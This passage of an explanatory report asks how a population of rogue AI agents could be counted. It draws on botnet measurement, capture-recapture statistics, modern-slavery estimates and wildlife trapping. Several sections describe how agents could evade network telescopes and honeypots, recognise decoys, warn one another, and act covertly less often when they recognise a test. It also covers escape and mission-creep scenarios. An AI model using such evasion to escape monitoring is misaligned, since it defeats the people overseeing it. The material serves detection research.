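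Counting addresses overstated the number of Torpig machines nearly sevenfold, so no standard correction works for every botnet. The two results also count different things. When a device restarted and caught Mirai again, it picked new numbers, and Griffioen counted it as a new infection. Some of the infections that an address count misses may therefore be repeat infections of the same device.

### What escapes both methods

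A machine behind a home router does not answer a scan, but a network telescope can record it if it sends probes to random addresses. If it sends none, both methods miss it.

Neither method works well on IPv6, the newer type of address. IPv6 has 2^128 addresses, so a full scan at ZMap's fastest speed would take more than 10^23 years. People who scan IPv6 instead choose targets from public lists, so a telescope receives traffic only from scanners whose lists include its addresses.

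The most serious gap for rogue AI is that telescopes can miss an agent that chooses its targets. A slow agent that sent one random probe a minute for 30 days would have about a 99% chance of reaching Merit's telescope, even at the telescope's present size. But a language model can search for vulnerable machines in a public index, or use saved passwords to move from one computer to the next. None of its traffic would then go to unused addresses, and the telescope would record nothing however many agents there were. The experiments so far do not show how an agent would find its targets, because Palisade's researchers set each target in advance and the Toronto worm spread inside an isolated network.

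Even an agent that scanned at random would be hard to recognise. Mirai's probes carried an accidental signature that researchers could find in its published code, but an agent that ran ZMap would send the same packets as any other user, so the packets would not show that a language model had given the command.

### Exposed model servers

Scans can find computers that would be useful to a rogue agent. Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, uses port 11434. If the owner lets it accept connections from the internet without a password, anyone who finds it can use the model. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,000 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half were set up for tool calling, which lets the model run code and contact other systems. The hosts were on both cloud and home networks, and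 a little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The 175,000 figure is a footprint, like the ten-day total for Torpig. The project made 7.23 million observations, or about 25,000 a day. If each observation is one host on one day, about a seventh of the hosts were exposed on an average day. This fits another SentinelLABS finding, that a persistent core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. If the scans identified hosts by address, address changes on home networks would have inflated the 175,000 figure further.

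Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, probed port 11434 every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found that exposure persisted and grew over the year and was heavily concentrated. Old software versions and the networks of cloud and hosting companies appeared throughout, so Xu and colleagues suggest that those companies could act on many of the servers.

The scans count exposed servers that rogue AIs could use, not rogue AIs themselves. The owner of an exposed server installed the model and is entitled to run it, but has mistakenly let others reach it. Support for tool calling makes a server more useful to a rogue agent but does not show that one is using it.

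A scan for agent gateways, the programs through which agents such as OpenClaw receive messages, would come closer to counting agents, because a gateway normally has an agent behind it. But a gateway most likely belongs to someone who set it up on purpose. The figure of 175,000 hosts counts model servers, not gateways.

The number of exposed servers could also fall because a worm was spreading. Mirai shut down common services on the devices it infected, so later scans could not reach those services. If a worm did the same to the model servers it captured, daily scans would show a drop that looked like owners fixing their mistakes.

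### Counting cheap devices

Estimates of the size of the Kimwolf botnet, which Anthropic used in its calculation about AI on cheap hardware, would depend heavily on the counting method. Scripps News reports that most of the botnet's two million or more devices were off-brand Android TV boxes, but does not say how they were counted. TV boxes usually sit behind home routers, so a scan would miss most of them. A network telescope would record only those that sent random probes, and a sinkhole would log the routers' addresses.

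If the two million were addresses, Torpig's ratio would put the number of boxes at about 290,000. If address sharing hid devices at the same rate as it hid infections in Griffioen's data, there would be about 3.6 million. Neither ratio was measured on TV boxes, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates of Kimwolf's size. The same ratios would change Anthropic's figure of 133,000 running models to between about 19,000 and 240,000.

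## Can overlapping lists show how many were never seen?

A sinkhole, an internet-wide scan and a network telescope each produce a list of machines, and each list omits machines that another might contain. If two lists cover the same population, the number of members they share helps estimate how many appear on neither. Ecologists call this capture–recapture, because they catch, mark and release animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch. The Danish fisheries scientist C. G. Johannes Petersen usually gets the credit, although Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, mentions research that traces the idea to estimates of human populations in 1662. British statisticians used a version of it to estimate how many people the 2011 census missed.

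### Two lists

Let n1 be the number of entries on the first list, n2 the number on the second, m the number on both, and N the unknown size of the population. If the second list is a fair sample, members of the first list should make up the same share of it as they do of the whole population:

m/n2 = n1/N

Rearranging this gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one list has 300 infected machines, another has 200, and 60 machines are on both. The first list contains 30% of the machines on the second, so it presumably contains 30% of all infected machines, which puts the total at 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 different machines, so 560 are on neither.

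The overlap depends partly on luck. If there are 1,000 machines and both lists are random samples, the overlap will fall between about 49 and 71 in nineteen cases out of twenty, which gives estimates from about 850 to 1,220. The errors are also lopsided. An overlap that is ten too small adds 200 to the estimate, while one that is ten too large takes off only 143, so on average the formula comes out slightly high. The statistician Douglas Chapman corrected for this:

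N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

For the lists above, Chapman's version gives about 991. The correction matters more when the overlap is small. For lists of 30 and 20 machines that share two, the first formula gives 300 and Chapman's gives 216.

### What goes wrong

*Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2017) sets out four usual assumptions: each member has one identifier that is the same on every list, the population does not change, every member is equally likely to appear on a list, and appearing on one list does not affect the chance of appearing on another. The table shows invented cases in which 1,000 machines are infected at any one time and one assumption fails.

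| What goes wrong | First list | Second list | Shared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Investigators miss a third of the matches | 300 | 200 | 40 | 1,500 |
| The second list has 100 false entries | 300 | 300 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Half the machines are replaced between the lists | 300 | 200 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Some machines are easier to catch than others | 300 | 200 | 90 | 667 |
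| The second list draws partly on the first | 300 | 200 | 120 | 500 |

A missed match makes one machine look like two, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. A false entry also raises it, because a machine that does not exist will rarely appear on the other list. A false match, which treats two machines as one, lowers the estimate.

Changes in the population distort the estimate less if they go in only one direction. If machines leave at random and none join, the estimate is right for the time of the first list. If machines join and none leave, it is right for the time of the second. When machines both leave and join, the estimate is too high. If owners clean half of the machines and a worm infects the same number of new ones, only 150 of the first 300 are still infected, and the second list catches about 30 of them. The estimate is then 2,000, which is double the number infected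 at any one time and exceeds the 1,500 infected over the whole period.

Investigators can avoid the gap by compiling both lists over the same weeks, but then a machine infected for a day is less likely to appear than one infected throughout. In the fifth row of the table, half of the machines have a 50% chance of being on the first list and a 35% chance of being on the second, while the other half have chances of 10% and 5%. The lists share 90 machines, even though neither was copied from the other, because the same machines are easy to find both times, so the estimate misses a third of the population. It also leaves out all members that have no chance of appearing on any list, such as machines that never send anything an investigator could record.

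Direct dependence between the lists has the same effect. If the people who compile the second list start from tips from the people who compiled the first, the overlap may double to 120 and the estimate falls to 500. An investigator who knows that the lists are positively dependent can still use the estimate as a lower limit, as Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013) point out in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*. Usually nobody knows whether the lists are dependent, and two lists alone cannot show it, because two independent samples from a population of 500 would be expected to have the same overlap.

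### A third list

A third list can reveal the dependence between the first two. Suppose list A has 300 machines, list B has 200, and 120 machines are on both, as in the last row of the table. Investigators also have a list C of 250 machines.

| | On C | Not on C |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 30 | 90 |
| On A only | 45 | 135 |
| On B only | 20 | 60 |
| On neither A nor B | 155 | unknown |

Seven of the eight counts are known, and the missing one is the number of machines on no list. All four counts are known for the 250 machines on C, so we can check whether A and B are independent there. If they were, 45 × 20 / 30 = 30 of these machines would be on neither A nor B, but the actual number is 155, about 5.2 times as many. Among the machines that C missed, independence would give 135 × 60 / 90 = 90 on neither list. If A and B depend on each other as strongly there as they do among C's machines,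 the number is about 5.2 times as large, or 465. Adding the 535 known machines brings the total to 1,000.

The general formula uses three digits to show whether a machine is on A, B and C, so that z110 is the number on A and B but not on C:

z000 = (z100 × z010 / z110) × (z111 × z001) / (z101 × z011)

The first bracket is the estimate for two independent lists, and the rest corrects for dependence. This assumes what statisticians call "no three-way interaction", meaning that the dependence between any two lists is the same whether or not a member is on the third.

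The data cannot be used to test this assumption, because the test would require the missing number, the count of machines on none of the lists. If A and B were half as dependent as assumed among the machines that C missed, the total would be about 770, and if they were twice as dependent, it would be 1,465. Both totals fit the seven known numbers as well as the original estimate does.

Adding more lists doesn't solve the problem. With t lists, there are 2^t − 1 known numbers and 2^t quantities to estimate, so the investigator always has to assume something about the last one, the interaction among all t lists. Zander and colleagues argue that this interaction matters less as the number of lists grows. But each new list also divides the same members among more combinations of lists, and many of these combinations end up empty. In the formula above, a zero count makes the estimated hidden population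 zero if it is in the numerator and infinite if it is in the denominator.

### Counting victims of modern slavery

Multiple-systems estimation is capture–recapture with three or more lists. One of its most disputed results is a 2014 estimate of how many people were held in modern slavery in the United Kingdom. Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, started from the 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking that the National Crime Agency had identified in 2013. Some had been formally assessed, while others were known only from intelligence reports.

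The names came from six kinds of source: local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, police forces, the National Crime Agency, other government bodies and the general public. Silverman merged the police and the agency into one list, which left five lists and 31 possible combinations of lists. Of the 2,744 people, 2,523 were on only one list. All the information about overlaps came from the other 221, of whom 214 were on two lists, six were on three and one was on four.

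Silverman fitted a log-linear model, which treats the expected number of people in each combination of lists as a product of factors. The model has a factor for each list and can have another for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than chance would produce. He began without any pair factors and repeatedly added the most useful one until a standard score that balances closeness of fit against complexity stopped improving. He then dropped one that was not statistically significant, which left six of the ten possible pair factors. He included no factors for groups of three or more lists.

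The model estimated 11,313 potential victims, with a 95% confidence interval of 9,918 to 13,046. The government published a range of 10,000 to 13,000. People known to local authorities were more likely than others to be known to the police or charities, perhaps because those organisations refer cases to one another. People reported by the public were less likely to be on other lists, possibly because those reports lacked the details needed for a match. Leaving out the public's list hardly changed the total. Silverman called the findings tentative because the assumptions were plausible but hard to verify, and warned that unrecognised duplicates might have made the total slightly too high.

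The estimate became part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015, and in 2018 the Home Office still called it the most robust one available. In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019), Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues refitted the same data with different choices of factors.

| Factors in the model | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs, chosen step by step (the 2014 model) | 11,313 | 9,918–13,046 |
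| All ten pairs | 11,233 | 6,155–20,761 |
| Nine pairs and two groups of three, chosen by removing factors one at a time | 5,552 | 4,407–7,485 |
| All ten pairs and all ten groups of three, with small numbers put in empty cells | 3,392 | 2,751–64,373 |

One of their objections is that, for the second row, Silverman used the data to decide which pairs to include, then calculated the interval as if he had known the right pairs all along. To test the effect of this, Whitehead and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial datasets from a model with 8,432 unseen victims. When they fitted all ten pairs to each dataset, the 95% intervals contained the true number 94.4% of the time. When they chose the pairs step by step, as in 2014, the intervals contained it only 39.1% of the time, and the average estimate was 12,193.

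The other objection is more serious because widening the interval cannot answer it. Nobody had given a reason to think that three-way interactions were absent, and 31 numbers, many of them zero, are too few to find out. Starting with all the factors and removing the least useful is as sound as starting with none and adding them, but here the two procedures gave intervals that do not overlap. In a second set of simulations, which included three-way interactions, the 2014 procedure never produced an interval that contained the true number. Those simulations used an extreme case, with only 648 unseen victims, from a model that the real data barely constrain, so they show how badly the method can fail but not that it failed in 2014.

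Whitehead and colleagues also pointed to two estimates of the number of victims in the Netherlands in 2014. One study estimated 17,812 and a later one estimated 7,840, again with intervals that do not overlap. They recommended no longer estimating the number of hidden victims and instead tracking the number of known victims over time, allowing for changes in how hard the authorities were looking.

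Vincent, Kevin Bales and four colleagues replied to the criticism in the same journal with *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). The six included Bales, who co-wrote the published version of the British estimate, and the three researchers behind the Dutch estimates. In the same year Silverman accepted part of the criticism in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*. He reported that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of fitting might choose one of them. He had also tried a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior judgement about how likely each value is. According to Whitehead and colleagues, an early version of this analysis that kept all the pairs gave an interval of 5,900 to 22,200.

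A later review of British methods still ranked multiple-systems estimation among the best available. The reviewers wrote in Policing Insight that the 2014 estimate had followed standard principles more closely than any other UK estimate, but that the country needed a new one because more offences now count as modern slavery. Much of the criticism can be right even if the method is better than the alternatives. The 2014 range was too narrow, because the same 2,744 names are consistent with a total of about 5,000 and with one of 20,000. Choosing between them depends on judgements about how the agencies work, which cannot be made from the lists alone.

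### Counting on the internet

Internet researchers can record millions of members by computer, whereas the National Crime Agency had 2,744. In *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation*, Weaver (2010) explained why large numbers are not enough for botnets. The population changes, infected machines differ in how easy they are to detect, and investigators record addresses, not machines. If 100 infected computers share an address, it turns up when any one of them is active. If a provider passes an address around among one infected computer and 99 clean ones, it turns up only when the infected one has it.

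Weaver proposed identifying machines by their behaviour. She studied Conficker-C, a version of the Conficker worm that in March 2009 began contacting random addresses to find other infected machines. Other researchers had worked out how the worm chose its ports, so its traffic was easy to recognise. Every infected machine ran the same code, so the number of contacts from an address should give some indication of how many machines were behind that address.

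In one laboratory test, an infected machine settled to about 200 contacts every five minutes. Weaver had data from a network that covered about 0.15% of all addresses, so such a machine would contact it three or four times an hour. An address that contacted it 360 times an hour would probably have about a hundred infected machines behind it. Real machines are less regular, because people switch them off at night and each restart sets off a burst of contacts. Weaver's model allowed for both by treating each machine as off, in a burst or returning to its normal rate. This method turns a count of addresses into an estimate of machines without matching individuals, but it works only for software that behaves predictably.

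Zander and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the number of addresses in use, whoever was using them. Each address is unique, so it is easy to match across lists. For their 2013 study they sent messages to every allocated IPv4 address and combined the replies with six other sources, including Wikipedia's edit records, a spam detector and the server logs of Steam, an online gaming service. They had to remove forged addresses from one source because these would have acted as false entries. They found 714 million addresses and estimated, using log-linear models, that the true number was 950 to 1,090 million, or more.

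The following year, *Capturing Ghosts* (2014) raised the estimate to 1.2 billion addresses, about 45% of the publicly routed address space. The team had seen about 750 million at the time, so more than a third of the total was inferred. *Beyond Counting* (2016), by Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues, allowed a partial check. It analysed the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of websites on servers around the world, and found that 1.2 billion different addresses had fetched something from the network during 2015.

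This is good evidence that most of the inferred addresses existed. It does not confirm the exact figure, because the logs are from the next year and leave out addresses that never contacted that company. In October 2015, about 8% of the addresses found by either method had answered a probe but were missing from the logs. The real total was probably a little higher than 1.2 billion, which fits the team's warning in 2013 that its results were likely too low. Nobody has a comparable log of people in slavery or of infected machines, so estimates of those populations can't be checked this way.

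Addresses that disappear are harder to deal with. In *Modern Slavery Research*, Silverman describes unfinished work with Rowland Seymour on reports of online child sexual abuse, where addresses drop out of use when someone detects or blocks them or their users leave. Silverman and Seymour are combining multiple-systems estimation with a model of how addresses appear and disappear.

### Matching sightings of rogue AI

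Applying the method to rogue AI would require at least two lists of sightings, and preferably more. One might come from decoys like Symantec's, another from a model company's record of stolen keys and a third from cloud companies' reports of hijacked servers. The first list records requests, the second accounts and the third machines, so every entry would have to refer to the same unit before an overlap between the lists meant anything.

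If the unit is the active agent, each agent needs an identity that stays the same when it moves to another machine or changes its own files, and each copy needs a new identity. Internet addresses and account keys don't work because an agent can change both. A fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code computed from the file, doesn't work either. Fifty agents running identical copies of an open-weight model would have the same fingerprint and look like one agent. If an agent retrains its model even slightly, its fingerprint changes and it looks like two.

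The text of an agent's instructions has similar weaknesses. The instructions that Symantec's decoy received, with their "Skynet" mode and 74 tools, were distinctive enough to recognise on another company's decoy. But every copy would presumably send the same text, and an agent made of text files, like the personality self-replicators, could reword its own. Investigators could count similar texts as matches, but they would have to decide how similar is enough. A loose rule makes the estimate too low by producing false matches, while a strict one makes it too high by missing true matches.

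The method needs a mark with two parts, one that all descendants of an agent inherit and one that is new for each copy. Mirai had something like this by accident. A shared pattern marked its probes and random numbers distinguished the infections, but those numbers changed at every restart. Weaver's approach needs no individual marks, but it would be difficult to transfer because Conficker's contacts followed a fixed program, whereas two copies of a language-model agent with different tasks might send very different amounts of traffic.

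Companies may also be unwilling to show each other their lists. In 2017, Zander and colleagues developed a way around this for internet addresses. Each participant encrypts its own list with a secret key and passes it on for the others to encrypt with theirs. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so an address on two lists becomes the same string on both. The participants can then count the matching strings without learning which addresses the others hold. The protocol assumes that everyone follows the rules, and it finds only exact matches, because even slightly different entries produce unrelated strings. It would suit account numbers but not instructions that an agent had reworded.

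Even with perfect matching, the lists might not be independent. If a security company publishes the signs by which it recognised an agent, other companies will look for the same signs, their lists will share more members and the estimate will fall. Whitehead and colleagues expected a similar effect among agencies that look for trafficking victims, because routine comparison would show them the gaps in their lists and lead them to cooperate, which would help victims but make the estimate less reliable. Other pairs of lists would share too few members, making the estimate too high. A model company's records include agents that use stolen keys but not agents that run a local model, so its list might share almost nothing with a list of hijacked graphics servers. For lists of 300 and 200 with no members in common, the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives no answer, and Chapman's gives 60,500.

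Overlapping lists are therefore more useful for a large, often sighted population than for one that is nearly gone. As sightings become rare, the overlap shrinks to a few cases and then to none. If both lists are empty, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of exactly zero, even if the investigators never switched on their equipment.

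## What happens to the count when members avoid detection?

Wild animals often break the assumptions behind the Lincoln–Petersen formula, so ecologists developed models for estimating their numbers anyway.

*Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations* (Otis, Burnham and colleagues, 1978) describes a typical study, in which biologists set out a grid of live traps and mark and release every animal they catch over several nights. The models let the chance of capture vary in three ways. It can change from night to night, for example because of rain, it can change after an animal's first capture, and it can differ between animals, perhaps because some have fewer traps within their home range. If all three happen at once, none of the models gives a valid estimate, and Otis and colleagues advise redesigning the study.

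### When a first capture changes behaviour

Trap shyness means that members are less likely to be caught after their first capture. Suppose a population has 1,000 members, and each sample catches an unmarked member with probability 0.2 but a marked one with probability 0.05. The first sample catches and marks 200 members. The second catches 160 of the 800 unmarked members and 10 of the 200 marked ones, for a total of 170. The estimate is 200 × 170 / 10 = 3,400, more than three times the true number, because the second sample contains too few marked members.

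Baited traps can have the opposite effect. If a first capture raised a member's probability of being caught again from 0.2 to 0.5, the second sample would contain 260 members, 100 of them marked, and the estimate would be 520. Otis and colleagues report two studies in which deer mice became easier to catch after their first capture. In one, the nightly chance of capture rose from about 9% for a new mouse to 23% for a marked one, and in the other it rose from 34% to 61%.

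Their solution is to ignore recaptures and use only each animal's first capture. This is the same calculation that biologists use in removal studies, where they take animals away instead of releasing them. As fewer unmarked animals remain, each sample contains fewer new ones, and the rate of decline indicates how many there were at the start. If u1 is the number of new members in the first sample and u2 the number in the second, the chance of capture is 1 − u2/u1, and the population is

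N = u1² / (u1 − u2)

In the trap-shy example, u1 is 200 and u2 is 160, so N = 40,000/40 = 1,000, which is correct.

The estimate is sensitive to chance, however. If the second sample happened to contain 170 new members, the estimate would be 1,333, and with 150 it would be 800. If the number of new members did not fall, the method would give no estimate. In the study with the 9% capture rate, ten nights of trapping caught 69 mice and gave an estimate of 112. The 95% interval was 50 to 174, so its lower end was below the number of mice already caught.

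Counting by removal works much better when each attempt catches a large share of the population. On a hunting ground in Poland, biologists drove hares into nets four times and removed 722, 191, 69 and 36. They estimated the original population at 1,039, with an interval of 1,023 to 1,055. The method depends on equal effort each time and no newcomers, and Otis and colleagues warn that nearby animals tend to move into an area that trappers have emptied.

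### Members that never enter a trap

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 members never enter a trap and each sample catches half of the other 400. Each sample contains 200 members, and 100 members appear in both, so the estimate is 400. The removal formula also gives 400, because the second sample contains 100 new members and 200² / (200 − 100) = 400. A population of 400 equally catchable members would produce the same numbers, so nobody could tell from these data that 600 members were missed.

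In a real test, published in 1967, Edwards and Eberhardt put 135 wild cottontail rabbits in a 40-acre enclosure and trapped them for 18 nights. Only 76 ever entered a trap. When Otis and colleagues analysed the data, their program estimated the population at 76, with an interval of about 75 to 77. That estimate is probably a computing error, because their model's equation gives about 96 for the same nightly catches, which is still far below 135. Otis and colleagues did see the low average chance of capture, at most about 10% a night, as a warning sign.

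### The same data from different populations

Unequal catchability is hard to correct because the data generally do not show how unequal it is. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that several reasonable models of how members differ can predict almost identical data but give very different totals, and that a larger sample does not help to choose between them.

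Link gave an example in a reply to Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini's *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (2006). Investigators take four samples from one of two populations. In the first population, three quarters of the members have a 25% chance of capture in each sample, and the other quarter have a 75% chance. In the second population, the chances vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and many members are close to 0. The table applies Link's proportions to a study that caught 650 members.

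| Number of captures in four samples | Members, if there are two types | Members, if the chances are spread smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 70 | 70 |
| Three | 120 | 120 |
| Two | 180 | 180 |
| One | 280 | 280 |
| None | 203 | 630 |
| Total | 853 | 1,280 |

This happens because the expected numbers of members caught once, twice, three times and four times depend only on the population's size and its averages of p, p², p³ and p⁴, where p is a member's chance of capture in one sample. In the second population, each of these averages is exactly two thirds of its value in the first, so with 50% more members it produces the same expected counts. Nobody could tell the two apart without knowing how many members escaped all four samples, and that number is unknown.

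Even when every member has some chance of capture, the data may not be enough to tell how many were missed. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, constructed two populations in which every member had at least a 5% chance of being in one or more of six samples. Both populations produced identical data, but for every 100 members seen, one had 22 unseen and the other had 15. In another example, with five samples, the two predictions were 83 and 156 unseen, and the data differed so little that only an extremely large study could have separated them.

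### Replies to Link

Holzmann and colleagues pointed out that the total can be estimated if the investigator knows the general form of the variation in members' chances of detection. For instance, four samples are enough if there are at most two types of member, and three are enough if the chances follow a beta distribution, the kind of smooth spread in Link's example. Link accepted the mathematics but replied that both columns of the example meet these conditions, so the investigator cannot tell from the data which form to assume.

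Another option is the jackknife, which extrapolates from the numbers of members caught once, twice and so on, without specifying how the chance of being caught is distributed among members. Otis and colleagues tried it on a study of Edinburgh's 420 taxis, in which observers recorded the taxis that passed them on ten days. When the observers changed places and times every day, they saw 283 taxis and the estimate was 471. When they kept to fixed places, they saw 241 and the estimate was 365, with an interval of 325 to 406 that did not contain the true number. These errors are modest, but Link argued that the jackknife also makes assumptions, which are harder to see. For example, it is not designed for a population with a few distinct types of member.

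Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, claimed to overcome the problem by using the complete likelihood, which is the probability that a given population would produce the data, including the total number of members seen. But for the 650 members in the table, the complete likelihood of the smaller population is only about 1.4 times that of the larger one. That is weak evidence, and the ratio would be the same whichever population was real.

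Link recommended measuring the traits that make members easier or harder to catch, which statisticians call covariates. In the previous section's example of unequal catchability, the estimate for 1,000 machines was 667. If investigators could tell the easily caught half from the other half, they would estimate 250 × 175 / 87.5 = 500 machines in the first half and 50 × 25 / 2.5 = 500 in the second, for the correct total of 1,000. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of two or three machines, and investigators cannot separately estimate the number of machines of a kind that never appears on any list.

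Newer methods can use many traits at once but still need an assumption that cannot be checked from the data. *drpop* (2021) describes software for such estimates, which requires some form of independence between lists. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) also looks for a plausible assumption rather than a way to avoid making one.

The remaining replies offer less than an estimate of the total. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of members whose chance of capture is above some threshold. In their simulations this gave smaller errors, even when the result was used as an estimate of the whole population. It is a sensible way to measure the visible part of a population, but it leaves out the members that are best at hiding.

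Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, thought Link too pessimistic, because the data do support a lower limit. One version, from the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of members seen, n, the number of samples, T, and the numbers caught exactly once and exactly twice, f1 and f2:

lower limit = n + (T − 1) f1² / (2T f2)

In the rabbit study, traps caught 43 rabbits once and 16 twice, so the lower limit is 76 + 17 × 43² / (2 × 18 × 16), or about 131. That is much closer to 135 than the published estimate. For the taxis, the formula gives about 395 and 314, both below the true 420. For the population with 600 members that never enter a trap, it gives 400, a correct lower limit but of little use.

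The formula allows for differences between members but not for changes in their behavior. In the trap-shy example, the samples catch 350 members once and 10 twice, so the formula gives a "lower limit" of about 3,400, although there are only 1,000 members. Mao also found that the data give no upper limit, which anyone claiming that few members are left would need.

### Why a different kind of detector helps

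Adding more detectors of the same kind helps find members that are hard to catch, but not members that avoid that kind of detector altogether. Small chances add up, as they do for probes that reach a network telescope. A hundred independent detectors that each have a 1% chance of catching a member have a 63% chance of catching it at least once. With ten samples instead of two, the investigators in the second example would find nearly all of the 400 catchable members and become more confident of the wrong answer.

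A different kind of detector can correct the undercount if every member has some chance of meeting it. Suppose that the two samples have caught 300 of the 400 catchable members, and a new method then detects 10% of all members, whether or not they enter traps. It finds 100 members, 30 of which the traps had also caught, so the estimate is 300 × 100 / 30 = 1,000. This is correct even though the traps missed the same members every time, because the new method samples the whole population fairly. Otis and colleagues similarly suggest comparing trap results for small mammals with footprints on smoked plates or dusty tiles.

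The two methods must not have the same weakness. If the new method detected 10% of the catchable members but only 5% of the others, it would find 70 members, again with 30 shared, and the estimate would be 700, which is still better than 400. If the investigators also knew that every member had at least a 5% chance of being detected by the new method, they could set an upper limit of about 70 / 0.05 = 1,400 members. But they would have to establish the 5% separately, for example by releasing members of their own and seeing how many the method found.

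### When a member can recognise a decoy

In experiments that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in 2025, the models tested took covert actions less often when they recognised that they were being tested. If rogue agents could recognise decoys in the same way, a count based on honeypots could be wrong in either direction. Agents that recognised decoys from the start would never be caught, and the estimate would be too low. Agents that learned to recognise them after one encounter would avoid later ones, and the estimate would be too high. Honeypot records alone would not show how many agents there were of each kind, so investigators could not tell which way to correct the count.

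Software agents could also pass on what they have learned, which none of the wildlife models allows for. Suppose the agents in the first sample warn the rest, and the chance of catching an agent for the first time falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The second sample then contains 80 new agents and 10 from the first sample. The true number is still 1,000, but the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 200 × 90 / 10 = 1,800. The removal estimate, which was correct when only the captured members changed, is 200² / (200 − 80) = 333. The removal estimate is more dangerous for defenders who are deleting the agents they catch, because new captures fall in the same way whether few agents are left or the remaining ones have learned to avoid capture.

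## Which traces of rogue AI could be counted today?

To correct a honeypot count with a different kind of detector, investigators would need records of rogue AI from another source. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for such records in *Signals in the Noise*, a study for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. They interviewed 14 specialists, including security engineers and people who track weapons programmes through public information, and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They graded each trace by how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would help detection. The table gives their grades, and its other two columns are based on what each record contains.

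| Trace | Who holds the records | Feasibility | Value | What it could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users post of manipulative or disobedient AI | Users, public websites | High | High | Count of reports |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | Whoever receives the work | High | High | Alarm |
| Traffic to model providers | Network operators, model companies | Medium | High | Partial count |
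| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | The system's operator | Medium | High | Alarm |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Cloud companies, some public records | Low (high with regulatory access) | High | Partial count |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | Institutions, public archives | High | Medium | Alarm |
| Public code and leaked keys | Code-sharing sites | High | Medium | Alarm |
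| Incident databases | Public databases | High | Medium | Count of reports |
| Software vendors' security records | Vendors, rating companies | Medium | Medium | Alarm |
| Habits in choosing domain names, cloud providers or wording | Public records, hosting companies | Medium | Medium | Partial count |
| Odd chains of decisions | The system's operator | Medium | Medium | Alarm |
| Activity without human pauses | Websites, network operators | Medium | Low | Alarm |

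Investigators can count agents from a record only if they can tell one agent's entries from another's. Otherwise the record is only an alarm, which shows that something happened but not how many agents were involved. Nobody has tested this distinction on a real case of rogue AI, because nobody has confirmed one.

The study covers two scenarios, one in which an agent escapes and gathers resources, and another in which an institution lawfully deploys an agent that gradually goes beyond its purpose. Procurement records and vendors' security records help mainly with the lawfully deployed agent, which Bollinger and colleagues consider the more urgent problem because current systems already have the abilities it requires. But the institution knows where that agent runs, so there is no hidden population to count.

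Some of the most useful records may not exist. One interviewee said that security teams responding to break-ins don't record whether an AI was involved, because knowing this doesn't help them stop the attack. A company could therefore have already logged a rogue agent's break-in as an ordinary intrusion.

### Traffic to model providers

An agent that relies on a frontier model has to send its requests to one of a small number of data-centre operators. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring these connections "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". An internet provider can see that a machine made the connection but, unlike the model company, can't see what it sent.

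So many ordinary programs now make these connections that their number reveals little about rogue AI. Bollinger and colleagues expect only unusual scale or timing to stand out. They estimate that a very active agent might produce five million tokens a day for about $75, which would be hard to notice on a large customer's bill. Some model companies also let business customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs. Another interviewee, a security engineer, said of years spent trying to flag abnormal behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures of known attacks had worked better.

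Outsiders see less as agents move to local hardware. When a company runs its agents in the cloud, the company and the model provider together hold detailed logs. An agent that runs on a laptop but calls a remote model leaves most of its traces on the laptop, and a network operator sees only its connections. If the model is on the laptop too, outsiders can learn about the agent only from what it does to other people's systems.

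Some interviewees thought local agents were a distant threat because models on consumer hardware reason poorly, and one expected rising memory prices to push more work to the large cloud companies. These arguments may hold for laptops, but they are less reassuring about stolen servers, which were powerful enough to run the models in the Palisade and Toronto experiments.

### Looking on the computer itself

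A company can search for agents on its own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for agents that employees run on Windows machines without approval. The program runs once an hour and checks which processes are connected to a known model service, whether those processes also run commands, and what AI software is installed. Because the employer manages the machines, the employer can find agents that an internet-wide scan would miss.

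Canale and Soulis also tested whether behaviour alone is enough to identify an agent. They wrote artificial agents that kept a connection open to a model service and regularly ran harmless commands. They then made "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to an ordinary service, such as a public library of Python software. Two simple rules that looked only for a connection combined with commands flagged all three twins. The full detector flagged none, because it also checked which service the program was connected to.

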